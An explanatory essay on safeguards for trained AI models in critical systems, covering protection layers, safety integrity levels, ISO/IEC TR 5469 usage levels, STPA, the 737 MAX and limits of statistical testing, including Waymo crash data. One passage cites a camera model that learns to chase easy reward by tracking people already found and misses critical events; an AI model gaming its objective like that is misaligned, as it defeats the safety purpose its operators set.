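# Whether AI in critical systems needs different safeguards from earlier automation

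## Earlier automation safeguards and what they assume

A critical system, such as a power station, airliner, railway or chemical works, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service. Relays, programmable controllers, autopilots and other automation with explicitly written rules have run large parts of these systems for decades. To keep this automation safe, engineers developed hazard analysis, shutdown systems, redundancy (spare equipment that can do the same job), operator training and accident reporting. Some manufacturers and operators now want to add trained models, whose behaviour comes from data instead of written rules. Whether the old safeguards still work with these models depends on what each safeguard does and the conditions it needs to work.

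### Layers of protection in a plant

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, with petrol at 550 cubic metres an hour. From about three the next morning, the tank's level gauge stopped changing while the petrol kept rising, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), and by 5.20 the tank should have been full. As a backup, a high-level switch independent of the gauge should have stopped the filling automatically. The official summary, quoted in Brazier's *buncefield why did it happen* (2011), says the switch was inoperable, so nothing alerted the control-room staff. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The regulators' report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, lists both devices among the root causes.

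A chemical reactor usually has several layers of defence. An ordinary controller keeps the process within its normal limits, for example by opening a cooling valve as the temperature rises. If a reading leaves those limits, an alarm alerts the operator, who works out what is wrong and acts. If the operator fails or runs out of time and the process passes a set limit, a separate shutdown system, known as a trip, forces it into a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the process can remain without causing harm, such as with a pump stopped. An action that keeps a system in a safe state or returns it there is called a safety function. The trip is also a guard, which is a simpler, separately built device that checks or overrides the main controller. Process engineers call it an independent protection layer.

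*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the reliability that a plant may claim for some of these parts. For an ordinary controller, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years. An operator in a well-designed control room fails to take the right action about once in ten demands, and once in a hundred at best. If the trip fails once in a hundred demands, the controller, a typical operator and the trip would all fail together about once in 11,000 years (11 × 10 × 100).

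That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. At Buncefield the switch could not work at all, so it did not reduce the risk; regular proof tests are meant to find such failures. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components, also removes protection that the calculation counts on. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003) therefore has designers check whether one cause could defeat two layers, for example whether the material that plugs a relief valve would also plug the trip's sensors.

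### The eight steps

Controllers and trips come late in a long engineering process. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides this process into eight steps, with an aircraft autopilot as the main example.

1. Describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people and other systems that the autopilot deals with.
2. Write the system requirements, which state the effects that the autopilot must have on that environment. In altitude-hold mode, it must keep the aircraft within some range of a set height.
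3. Analyse the hazards, by looking for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Write the safety requirements. These constrain the system's behaviour and set acceptable failure rates. In civil aviation no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.
5. Validate the requirements, by establishing that they eliminate or mitigate every hazard. A fix can bring hazards of its own: a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay may itself fail, and that failure goes back into the analysis. The team repeats the work until nothing new turns up.
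6. Specify how the system is to work.
7. Build it and verify it, by showing that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. Engineers do this with reviews, tests and sometimes mathematical proof, or with a guard that checks the system as it runs.
8. Assemble the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It should deliver two judgements, how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that estimate.

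Steps 2 and 4 are easy to confuse. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes them using the example of an automated car. One system requirement is that the car take the correct lane for an upcoming turn. A car could do this and still cause a crash, so the matching safety requirement is that it never cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to speed up, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

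All eight steps concern a whole system in a particular place. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and looks at software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mostly on code reviews, static analysis (automated inspection of the code) and testing. They trace the accidents to step 5 and the steps that feed it. Their example is MCAS, the automatic function behind two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The developers of MCAS had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Ground-based industry also seems to have had more trouble specifying systems than building them. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses incidents that involved control systems, and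 FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of 34 of them: inadequate specification (44%), changes after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). The sample is small, and the analysis dates from 1995.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. A short guide to it (IEC, 2004) uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis identifies the required safety function, which is to cut the motor's power and apply the brake when the cover is lifted by 5 mm or more, so that the blade stops within one second. A risk assessment then determines how reliable this function has to be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate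 it, and on whether someone lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In this example, the result is safety integrity level 2.

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands for how often a safety function may fail. If a function has to act at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard measures its chance of failing when needed. If it acts more often, or continuously, the standard measures its dangerous failures per hour.

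| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs describes SIL 4 as at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. For a continuous function, the strict end of SIL 4 is one failure in about 114,000 years, far longer than anyone could run a test. The level applies to everything the function needs, which for the blade means the cover switch, circuit, motor and brake together.

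How engineers show that they have reached a level depends on why things fail. Random hardware failures come from wear, corrosion and other physical decay. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will stick, but a large number of relays fail at a predictable rate, which engineers can use to calculate how often the safety function will fail and how much a spare relay would help. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, manufacture or procedures, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do, even after the part is replaced with an identical one. Software failures are systematic. Khlaaf gives the example of two program threads wrongly accessing the same variable at the same time.

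IEC 61511 states that nobody can calculate the rate of systematic failures in advance, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. For software, a SIL therefore mostly describes the rigour of the development work. Higher levels require developers to use stricter methods to specify, design, review and test the software.

### What has to be true for the safeguards to work

All this rests on assumptions about earlier automation. None of them was ever perfectly true, but they were usually true enough.

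Earlier safeguards assume that people can specify the behaviour in advance. The requirements for the blade fit into two sentences, and IEC 61508 requires engineers to settle them completely before they design anything. HSE's incident figures show that specifications for relays and written code were often bad, but in those cases somebody had left out something that a more careful person could have included.

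An assessor can then check the product against the specification. This normally relies on a detailed understanding of how the product works, which the process industry makes easier by restricting its programming languages. Ladder diagrams, for example, look much like the relay circuits they replaced, and a plant engineer can read them. Even so, the IEC concedes in its guide that nobody can in practice find every failure mode of a complex system or test everything it might do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, adds that components that each meet their specification can still be dangerous in combination.

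Approval also assumes that the product will stay the same, because the evidence for it covers one version and is of little use for judging the next. Under IEC 61511, a plant has to identify every hardware and software part of its shutdown system, keep unauthorised parts out of service, and review and approve any change other than a like-for-like replacement. A fifth of the incidents HSE examined began with changes after commissioning, which shows what happens when plants are lax about controlling changes.

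Engineers also count on failures staying local. Within a plant, they keep protection layers independent, physically separate and different in design. Keeping failures from spreading between plants used to take little effort. When a gauge stuck on a tank at Buncefield, it did not make gauges stick at other plants. Shared software had weakened this assumption before anyone put a trained model in a control room. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when one faulty update to a security product disabled computers around the world.

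The remaining assumption is that a person can take over. HSE attaches conditions to its figure of one failure in ten. For safety-critical alarms, it expects a simple written response to each alarm, training in that response, and a workload that the plant has stated and verified. The operator also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A plant operator can often stop the process, but an aircraft in flight is safe only while someone or something keeps controlling it.

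### Written rules and trained models

A written rule for a tank might be to close the inlet valve if the level passes 90%. An engineer can read the rule, ask whether 90% is the right threshold, and test the rule at 89% and 91%.

Now suppose the plant uses a camera, and the software has to judge from the picture whether the tank is nearly full. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels mean "nearly full", so developers collect thousands of pictures labelled with the right answer and choose a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. A training procedure then changes those numbers little by little until the model's answers match the labels in most cases. The developers design the procedure, but what the model responds to also depends on the pictures. If the full tanks in the training pictures all happened to be in evening light, the model may have learned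 to respond to the light.

A fault like that is systematic, because no part has worn out and every copy of the model will misjudge the same picture in the same way. There is also no faulty line of code to correct. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on better data, which can change answers that were right before. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each part of a machine can fail and what would follow. Khlaaf objects to applying this method to AI because it finds broken components, and a trained model can do harm with every component intact. Bloomfield and Rushby expect learned software to make steps 6 and 7 of the eight difficult, because nobody knows well enough how it works in any given instance. General-purpose models, which developers build without one application in mind, make steps 1 to 5 difficult as well.

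The line between written rules and trained models is not sharp. Industry has long used simple statistical models, such as a straight-line formula that estimates product quality from temperature and pressure. The formula is fitted to plant records, but an engineer can read its three coefficients and work out what it will do at the extremes. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) describes the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act as counting statistical estimation and logic-based programs as AI, alongside neural networks. Written software can also grow until its behaviour looks unpredictable to the people who maintain it. For someone who has to approve a system, whether anyone can follow what the software will do matters more than whether it is labelled AI.

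The treatment of AI in IEC 61508 is changing. Sovrano and Masetti read the 2010 edition as recommending against AI from SIL 2 upwards because AI makes software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its requirements. Voting on the first part of a new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Draft text from the British standards body BSI sorts AI into "software technology classes". The standard would apply to class I as it stands, and to class II only with additional requirements from a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

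There are three main views on whether AI in critical systems needs different safeguards. Some engineers think the same safeguards are enough if people use them. *Unsafe at any AUC* lends support to this view by arguing that many people abandoned ordinary requirements engineering because they believed machine learning was a wholly new kind of software. Others would keep the same safety goals but ask for extra evidence that a trained model meets them, which is roughly the draft's approach to class II. Still others think some uses need separate limits. For example, a trained model might be allowed to advise an operator but never to control the only means of shutting down a reactor.

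## Defining the AI's role and the hazards it can cause

Anyone approving a trained model for a critical system first has to decide whether it will stay apart from safety functions, influence one or perform one, and then work out what harm it could do in that role. Suppose a model reads a fuel tank's level from a camera picture. It could draw a trend line on a manager's screen, set the speed of the inlet pump, or act as the only device that stops the pump before the tank overflows. A wrong reading would do little harm on the manager's screen, but in the last role it could cause a petrol spill.

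### Usage levels and technology classes

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a scheme for this decision in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A technical report offers guidance that engineers are not required to follow. At the time, the established safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it.

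The scheme assigns a model one of six usage levels, based on what it does in the system, and a technology class, based on how well existing standards can cover its development and review.

| Level | The model's place | How this might look at a fuel tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, which can act automatically on the model's decisions | The model closes the inlet valve when it judges the tank nearly full |
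| A2 | Inside the safety system, but making no automatic decisions | The model checks whether the high-level switch is healthy |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps write the program that closes the valve |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps write a program that displays the switch's condition |
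| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The model sets the filling rate, and so affects how often the switch must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have separated the two | The model forecasts next month's deliveries on an unconnected computer |

Level C is easy to underrate. In the earlier reactor example, an ordinary controller, an operator and a trip all failed together about once in 11,000 years, assuming the controller fails dangerously once in eleven years. If a model replaces that controller and drives the process to its limit once a year, all three fail together about once in 1,000 years (1 × 10 × 100). The trip is as reliable as before, but it has to act eleven times as often.

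The technology class depends mainly on whether people can understand and check what the model has learned. Class I is for AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. A straight-line formula with coefficients chosen by an engineer belongs here, and so can a formula fitted to data if engineers analyse and verify the coefficients afterwards. For class II, existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify extra methods that cover the rest. For class III, no known methods would be enough. A single product can contain more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

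Together, the level and the class determine what a developer may do:

- **Class I, any level:** the developer can apply existing safety standards.
- **Class II, levels A1 to C:** the developer needs existing standards plus further requirements suited to the application.
- **Class III, levels A1 to C:** the scheme offers no route to approval, because ISO and the IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published it.
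- **Any class, level D:** existing standards are enough, even for an opaque model, whose outputs an assessor cannot trace to reasons that can be checked.

Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning after it goes into service.

A neural network is in class II rather than class III if its developers can find methods that reduce the risk far enough. No measurement settles this, so they have to argue for the classification. The argument might succeed for a network that inspects welds and fail for a similar one that looks for pedestrians. It may be easier to change the model's role. Where engineers cannot build reliable tests for a model, TR 5469 suggests redesigning the system to separate the risks from the model's influence, which in effect moves the model to level C. The report also outlines three architectures for containing a model, which use a backup, a set of limits,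 or several models that vote.

ISO and the IEC are preparing a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, members of the committees for AI and for functional safety are drafting it jointly. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project listing, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft is still open to technical changes. Until Part 1 is final, an approver has no settled list of extra requirements for class II systems.

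### A hydrogen forecast at level D

A recent design shows how engineers might use level D. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) consider bunkering, the transfer of fuel from the shore to a ship. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. At that concentration, an emergency shutdown automatically stops the pumps and closes the valves. Shutdowns are expensive, so operators want to prevent them, but the sensors measure only the current concentration. A detailed physical simulation could predict where the gas will go, but it takes hours.

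The model makes its forecast in seconds. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and the system averages their estimates. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts the concentration throughout the space, with a range of uncertainty. If the forecast approaches 4%, the display shows recommended steps, such as slowing the transfer or turning on ventilation. The operator decides whether to take them. The model cannot carry out any action, and the shutdown runs on conventional logic that does not use the forecast. For these reasons, Flehmig and colleagues place the model at level D.

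The researchers trained and tested the model on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen released into a channel 5.8 metres long, with leaks of roughly 0.04 to 1.27 grams per second. On test data, the estimated leak rate was off by 0.052 grams per second on average. Given the true leak rate, the Gaussian process forecast concentrations with an average error of 1.76 percentage points. With the estimated rate, which is all it would have on a ship, the error rose to 2.49 points.

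Flehmig and colleagues compare the 1.76 points with the sensors' own accuracy of 1 point. Operators would care more about the 4% limit, and an error of 2.49 points is more than half of that. The average concentration in the test data was about 10%, so the typical error near the limit may be different. The results are more worrying for leaks above 1 gram per second, where there was little training data and the networks severely underestimated the leak. This also lowers the concentration forecast, which is therefore likely to understate the danger when it is greatest.

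None of this affects the level D classification, which depends only on whether the model can interfere with the safety function, so even a forecast that was always wrong could qualify. The classification also doesn't show whether the shutdown is reliable enough. The design assumes the shutdown meets its required SIL without the model, and the plant would have to demonstrate this separately.

Even the level is open to dispute, since Flehmig and colleagues present it as their own interpretation of TR 5469. That report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act. The Flehmig forecast is meant to help operators avoid shutdowns, so an assessor could reasonably put it at level C. The developers would then have to show that the model is class I or II, and it could no longer learn while in use. The case for level D is stronger if the plant claims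 no safety benefit from the forecast and designs the shutdown system as if the model were absent.

The forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensors, whose readings are copied to the model. If a sensor fails to detect the gas, both may miss it, so a plant could not count them as two independent layers of protection. An input guard, which checks the incoming data for gaps and stuck readings, and a separate monitor are meant to catch data that the model can't handle, but neither exists yet. Flehmig and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say the trained model cannot be moved directly to a real ship's tank connection space, which would probably have fans and its own obstructions to gas flow.

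### Fault trees and unsafe control actions

To defend a usage level, engineers have to know how the model could contribute to an accident. A long-established way to find out is to draw a fault tree, with the event they want to prevent at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. Engineers multiply the probabilities at an AND gate if the causes are independent, and can add the probabilities at an OR gate if they are small.

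For a tank like the one at Buncefield, the top event would be an overflow. If the ordinary level control fails to stop the filling once in eleven years and the independent high-level switch fails once in a hundred demands, an AND gate combines them to give an overflow about once in 1,100 years. If a maintenance error that disables both devices also leads to an overflow once in 200 years, adding it through an OR gate raises the total to about once in 170 years, and most of those overflows come from the error. Fault trees are good at exposing this kind of shared weakness.

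If a camera model replaces the level gauge, the fault tree needs a box for "model reads a full tank as half full", but the engineers have no wear rate to put in it. They also have to think of the conditions that would cause the misreading, such as evening light or a wet lens, because the tree will omit any they miss.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks at control instead. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a process under control, which can happen even if every part works. The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls the process, including the people. They then take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe:

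- to leave the action out,
- to carry it out at all,
- to carry it out too early, too late or in the wrong order,
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, they work out what could lead a person or a machine to do each of these things.

Flehmig and colleagues recommend STPA for systems that contain AI. Their own design shows why, because the operator could make the wrong decision about ventilation without any component failing. The operator might leave the fans off because the forecast for a large leak is too low, or turn them on too late because the model fixes its estimate of the leak rate after ten seconds and a damaged seal could tear further after that. The operator might also turn the fans off too soon. The model has no input for ventilation, so once the fans are running, its forecast still describes a room without them. In all these cases, the shutdown should still act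 at 4% if its sensors detect the gas, but the operator loses the early warning the model was meant to provide.

STPA does not produce a failure rate, so it cannot show that a function meets a SIL. Its results also depend on how complete the diagram is. If the analysts forget that a maintenance contractor can change the ventilation settings, they won't ask what happens when the contractor does so. For a trained model, it makes sense to use STPA to find dangerous situations and a fault tree to work out how they combine with equipment failures.

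### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS was ordinary software written by programmers. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. A sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down. It could do so again after the pilots corrected the movement.

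The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 false sensor readings set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The software did what its specification required, so it would have passed a code review against that specification and a test of whether the tailplane moved when the software received a large angle. The mistakes were in the requirements, which allowed one sensor to trigger the function repeatedly. Boeing's safety assessment had also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and counter it within seconds, but both crews were dealing with several other warnings at the time. Boeing later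 changed the requirements so that MCAS compares the two sensors, stays off if they disagree, and pushes the nose down only once for each high-angle event.

A fault tree could have shown that a single sensor led to an unwanted nose-down command, with no AND gate between them. But the severity engineers assigned to that command depended on how they expected the pilots to respond. STPA includes the pilots in its diagram, so analysts directly examine what the pilots would see and why they might not respond as expected.

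The case fits Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that accidents to modern aircraft come from faults in requirements, not in verification. If they are right, an approver should spend more effort examining what the system is supposed to do. Their claim doesn't justify less verification for AI, though, because aviation software has had decades of strict code review and testing, and those methods work far less well on a trained model.

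Bad requirements and failures to verify are also harder to tell apart in a model. TR 5469 explains that during training, the choice of data takes the place of a detailed written specification. If a model misses a pedestrian in a long coat because few of the training pictures showed long coats, engineers could disagree about whether the cause was a bad requirement or a failure to verify.

A developer can make the same kind of mistake as Boeing by choosing the wrong score for the model to maximise. TR 5469 gives the example of a sweeping camera that earns a reward for detecting people. The model may learn to follow people it has already found, because that earns a steady reward, and miss a critical event elsewhere while still scoring very well.

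Fixing a hazard is also less straightforward. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually give each hazard its own countermeasure and test it separately. With a model, they may add training pictures of people in long coats, but they can't isolate what those pictures changed. Retraining can also make previously correct answers wrong, so the team has to recheck the whole hazard list each time.

### Operating domains

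An operating domain is the set of conditions under which a system is approved to work. Earlier automation has one too. A pressure switch, for example, has limits on temperature, vibration and voltage. Engineers can usually list those limits because they know how the switch works. They also know, without testing, that the colour of the wall behind it doesn't affect it.

The wall or the evening light might affect a model that reads pictures. The model also has no basis for handling conditions missing from its training data. The tank camera's domain would have to cover the light, the weather, the state of the lens, the type of camera and perhaps the paint on the tank. Even within those limits, the model may have learned some things imperfectly.

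TR 5469 recommends that developers set the boundary as precisely as they can, then use the data to connect it to the hazard analysis. For each dangerous situation on the list, they check that the data includes enough varied examples of it, covering its reasonable variations. They also check that the model's answer stays the same across small changes that a person would regard as unimportant. For the tank, thousands of pictures of full tanks would be no use if none showed a full tank at night in the rain.

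A boundary is useful only if something can detect when the system has crossed it. In the hydrogen design, Flehmig and colleagues say that leaks above 1 gram per second lie outside what they have verified and should trigger manual supervision. But the system's only measure of the leak rate is the estimate from its neural networks, which is too low for leaks of that size. A large leak could therefore look like a moderate one inside the verified range. The design treats a wide spread among the seven networks' estimates as a warning sign, because the spread may grow when a leak is unusual, but the researchers describe this as a rough indicator. A plant would do better to define the boundary by something it can measure without the model, such as the supply pressure or whether the fans are on.

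Maintenance can also take a system out of its domain. In one example from TR 5469, a replacement sensor has a different bias voltage, which shifts all the readings. Under IEC 61511, a plant does not need to review a like-for-like replacement of a part. A technician might reasonably see the new sensor as like for like, even though its readings differ from anything in the model's training data. The definition of the domain therefore has to specify the sensors in enough detail for maintenance staff to recognise a change that matters.

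### Hazards on open roads

A factory owner can often control the surroundings in which a model works. If the model has trouble with sunlight, the owner can cover the window, and if it has trouble recognising people, a fence can keep them out. A car maker has no such control over public roads. Ten features of a road scene, such as weather, light and road surface, with five possible values each, produce almost ten million combinations, not counting what other people decide to do.

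*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how three documents divide up the hazards of automated driving. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults, including design faults. ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, where the equipment has no fault but cannot cope with the situation. An example would be an undamaged camera dazzled by low sunlight. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI and is meant to be used with the other two. An engineer who looked only for faults could complete the work under ISO 26262 without identifying the dazzled camera as a hazard.

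ISO/PAS 8800 also relates the hazards to the operating domain. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends that developers draw their AI safety requirements from several sources, including a definition of the inputs the model may receive and any insufficiencies found once the system is in use. The paper applies this to the part of an automated car that detects whether the car is inside its approved area. That part needs its own hazard analysis because, if it wrongly places the car inside the area, the car may keep driving in conditions it isn't approved for.

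Insufficiencies that appear only in use show that the original list of hazards was incomplete. Adding scenarios to a simulator helps engineers test variations of known dangers, such as the same near miss in rain, fog and darkness, but someone must first think of the near miss. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends physical tests partly because they can reveal hazards that the analysis overlooked. It also suggests turning reported incidents into new simulated scenarios.

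Engineers listing hazards have no clear point at which to stop. A list can cover every hazard they know about, but they can't tell from it how many are missing. Restricting a self-driving car to mapped streets, low speeds and dry weather removes many hazards and makes it easier to stop safely when something unexpected happens. Even then, a child can run into the street or a delivery van can shed its load. A general-purpose model with no fixed use has no domain to narrow in this way.

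## Showing by testing that dangerous failures are rare enough

Running a system for long enough in realistic conditions may reveal hazards that the engineers didn't list. A long run without failure also lets approvers estimate the failure rate and compare it with a target, such as a SIL or the death rate of human drivers. They can calculate how long the run must be, but for the strictest targets it is too long to be practical.

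### The 3/r rule

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of r per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance that it runs for t hours without a dangerous failure is then e^(−rt). To avoid accepting a system whose rate is r or worse, the approver needs a test long enough that such a system would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt = ln 20, or about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below r therefore takes about 3/r hours of operation without a dangerous failure. The same rule works for miles, or for the number of times a trip has to act.

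In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

Road deaths are more common. To show that its death rate is no higher than 1.26 per 100 million miles, roughly the recent US rate, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the lower 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

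Passing such a test shows only that the rate is probably below r. Measuring the rate takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. Cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 240 million miles without a death. After one death, the distance needed to pass rises to about 380 million miles.

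### The same limit in conventional software

Two papers published in 1993 showed that this limit already applied to ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

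Testers might try to shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with records of a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

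Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula implies that testing would take over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that handles a single input a day. Testing a plant's automatic shutdown system might take close to the shorter time, if engineers can produce realistic demands that quickly and know the right response to each.

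Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that if an observer who knew nothing about a program beforehand sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can justify only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. The observer can be 95% confident of only about the next 53 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered what evidence besides testing could raise confidence. A developer's record helps a little, but ten successes in ten projects still leave about a one-in-twelve chance that the next project falls short. Mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. They concluded that combining this evidence with testing would support somewhat stronger claims, though still nowhere near one failure in a billion hours.

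Regulators approved such systems anyway. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on flight-critical software, although the agency's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify the software, according to *Design for Validation*. Aviation guidance sets no numerical failure rate for software errors and calls for disciplined development instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, by contrast, highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while admitting that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

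The accident record that Bloomfield and Rushby describe suggests that disciplined development has worked, and some engineers concluded that numerical claims were unnecessary. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected that conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wanted assessors to state their confidence in each claim, and complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence about which development practices work.

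The limit on testing is therefore not new, but a trained model offers much less of the other evidence that can supplement tests. With written software, reviewers could read the code, designers could keep it simple, and a new version could differ from a trusted one in a few places that engineers understood. The approver of a trained model has to rely more on test results, which are weakest for the rarest failures.

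A model may also make a huge number of decisions. Lohn (2020) calculated in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that a classifier processing ten images a second would have to get 99.999997% of them right to make fewer than one error in a thousand hours. That target is too strict for a car, which sees the same pedestrian in many successive images and can tolerate one misreading. But if the pedestrian's coat causes a misreading in one image, it may well cause another in the next.

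### What Waymo's record can settle

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to test some of these claims on real roads. Waymo, the US robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

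| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Chance could explain a count of three if the benchmark predicted eight, but not when it predicts 58. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes of all three kinds than the benchmark predicts for those streets.

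These results don't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.4 deaths over this distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have one death or none about 15% of the time. Waymo has driven more than the 240 million miles in the earlier calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. The company does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. The national rate is also only a rough guide to city streets, because it includes motorways and country roads.

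Minor crashes are also hard to compare with those of human drivers. Since June 2025, US regulators have required operators to report only some of the crashes that cause no injuries and under $1,000 of damage. No data on human drivers follow the same rule, so Waymo (2025) dropped its comparison for the broadest category of crashes.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes motorways. Analysts count crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population. They also weight the parts of each city where Waymo drives most more heavily, since crash rates vary from street to street.

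An estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for the two more severe categories. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in 2025, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. That study divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). In the newer data, injury crashes of that type are 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes are only 48% below it. Jang's own analysis helps explain the difference. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless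 cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead.

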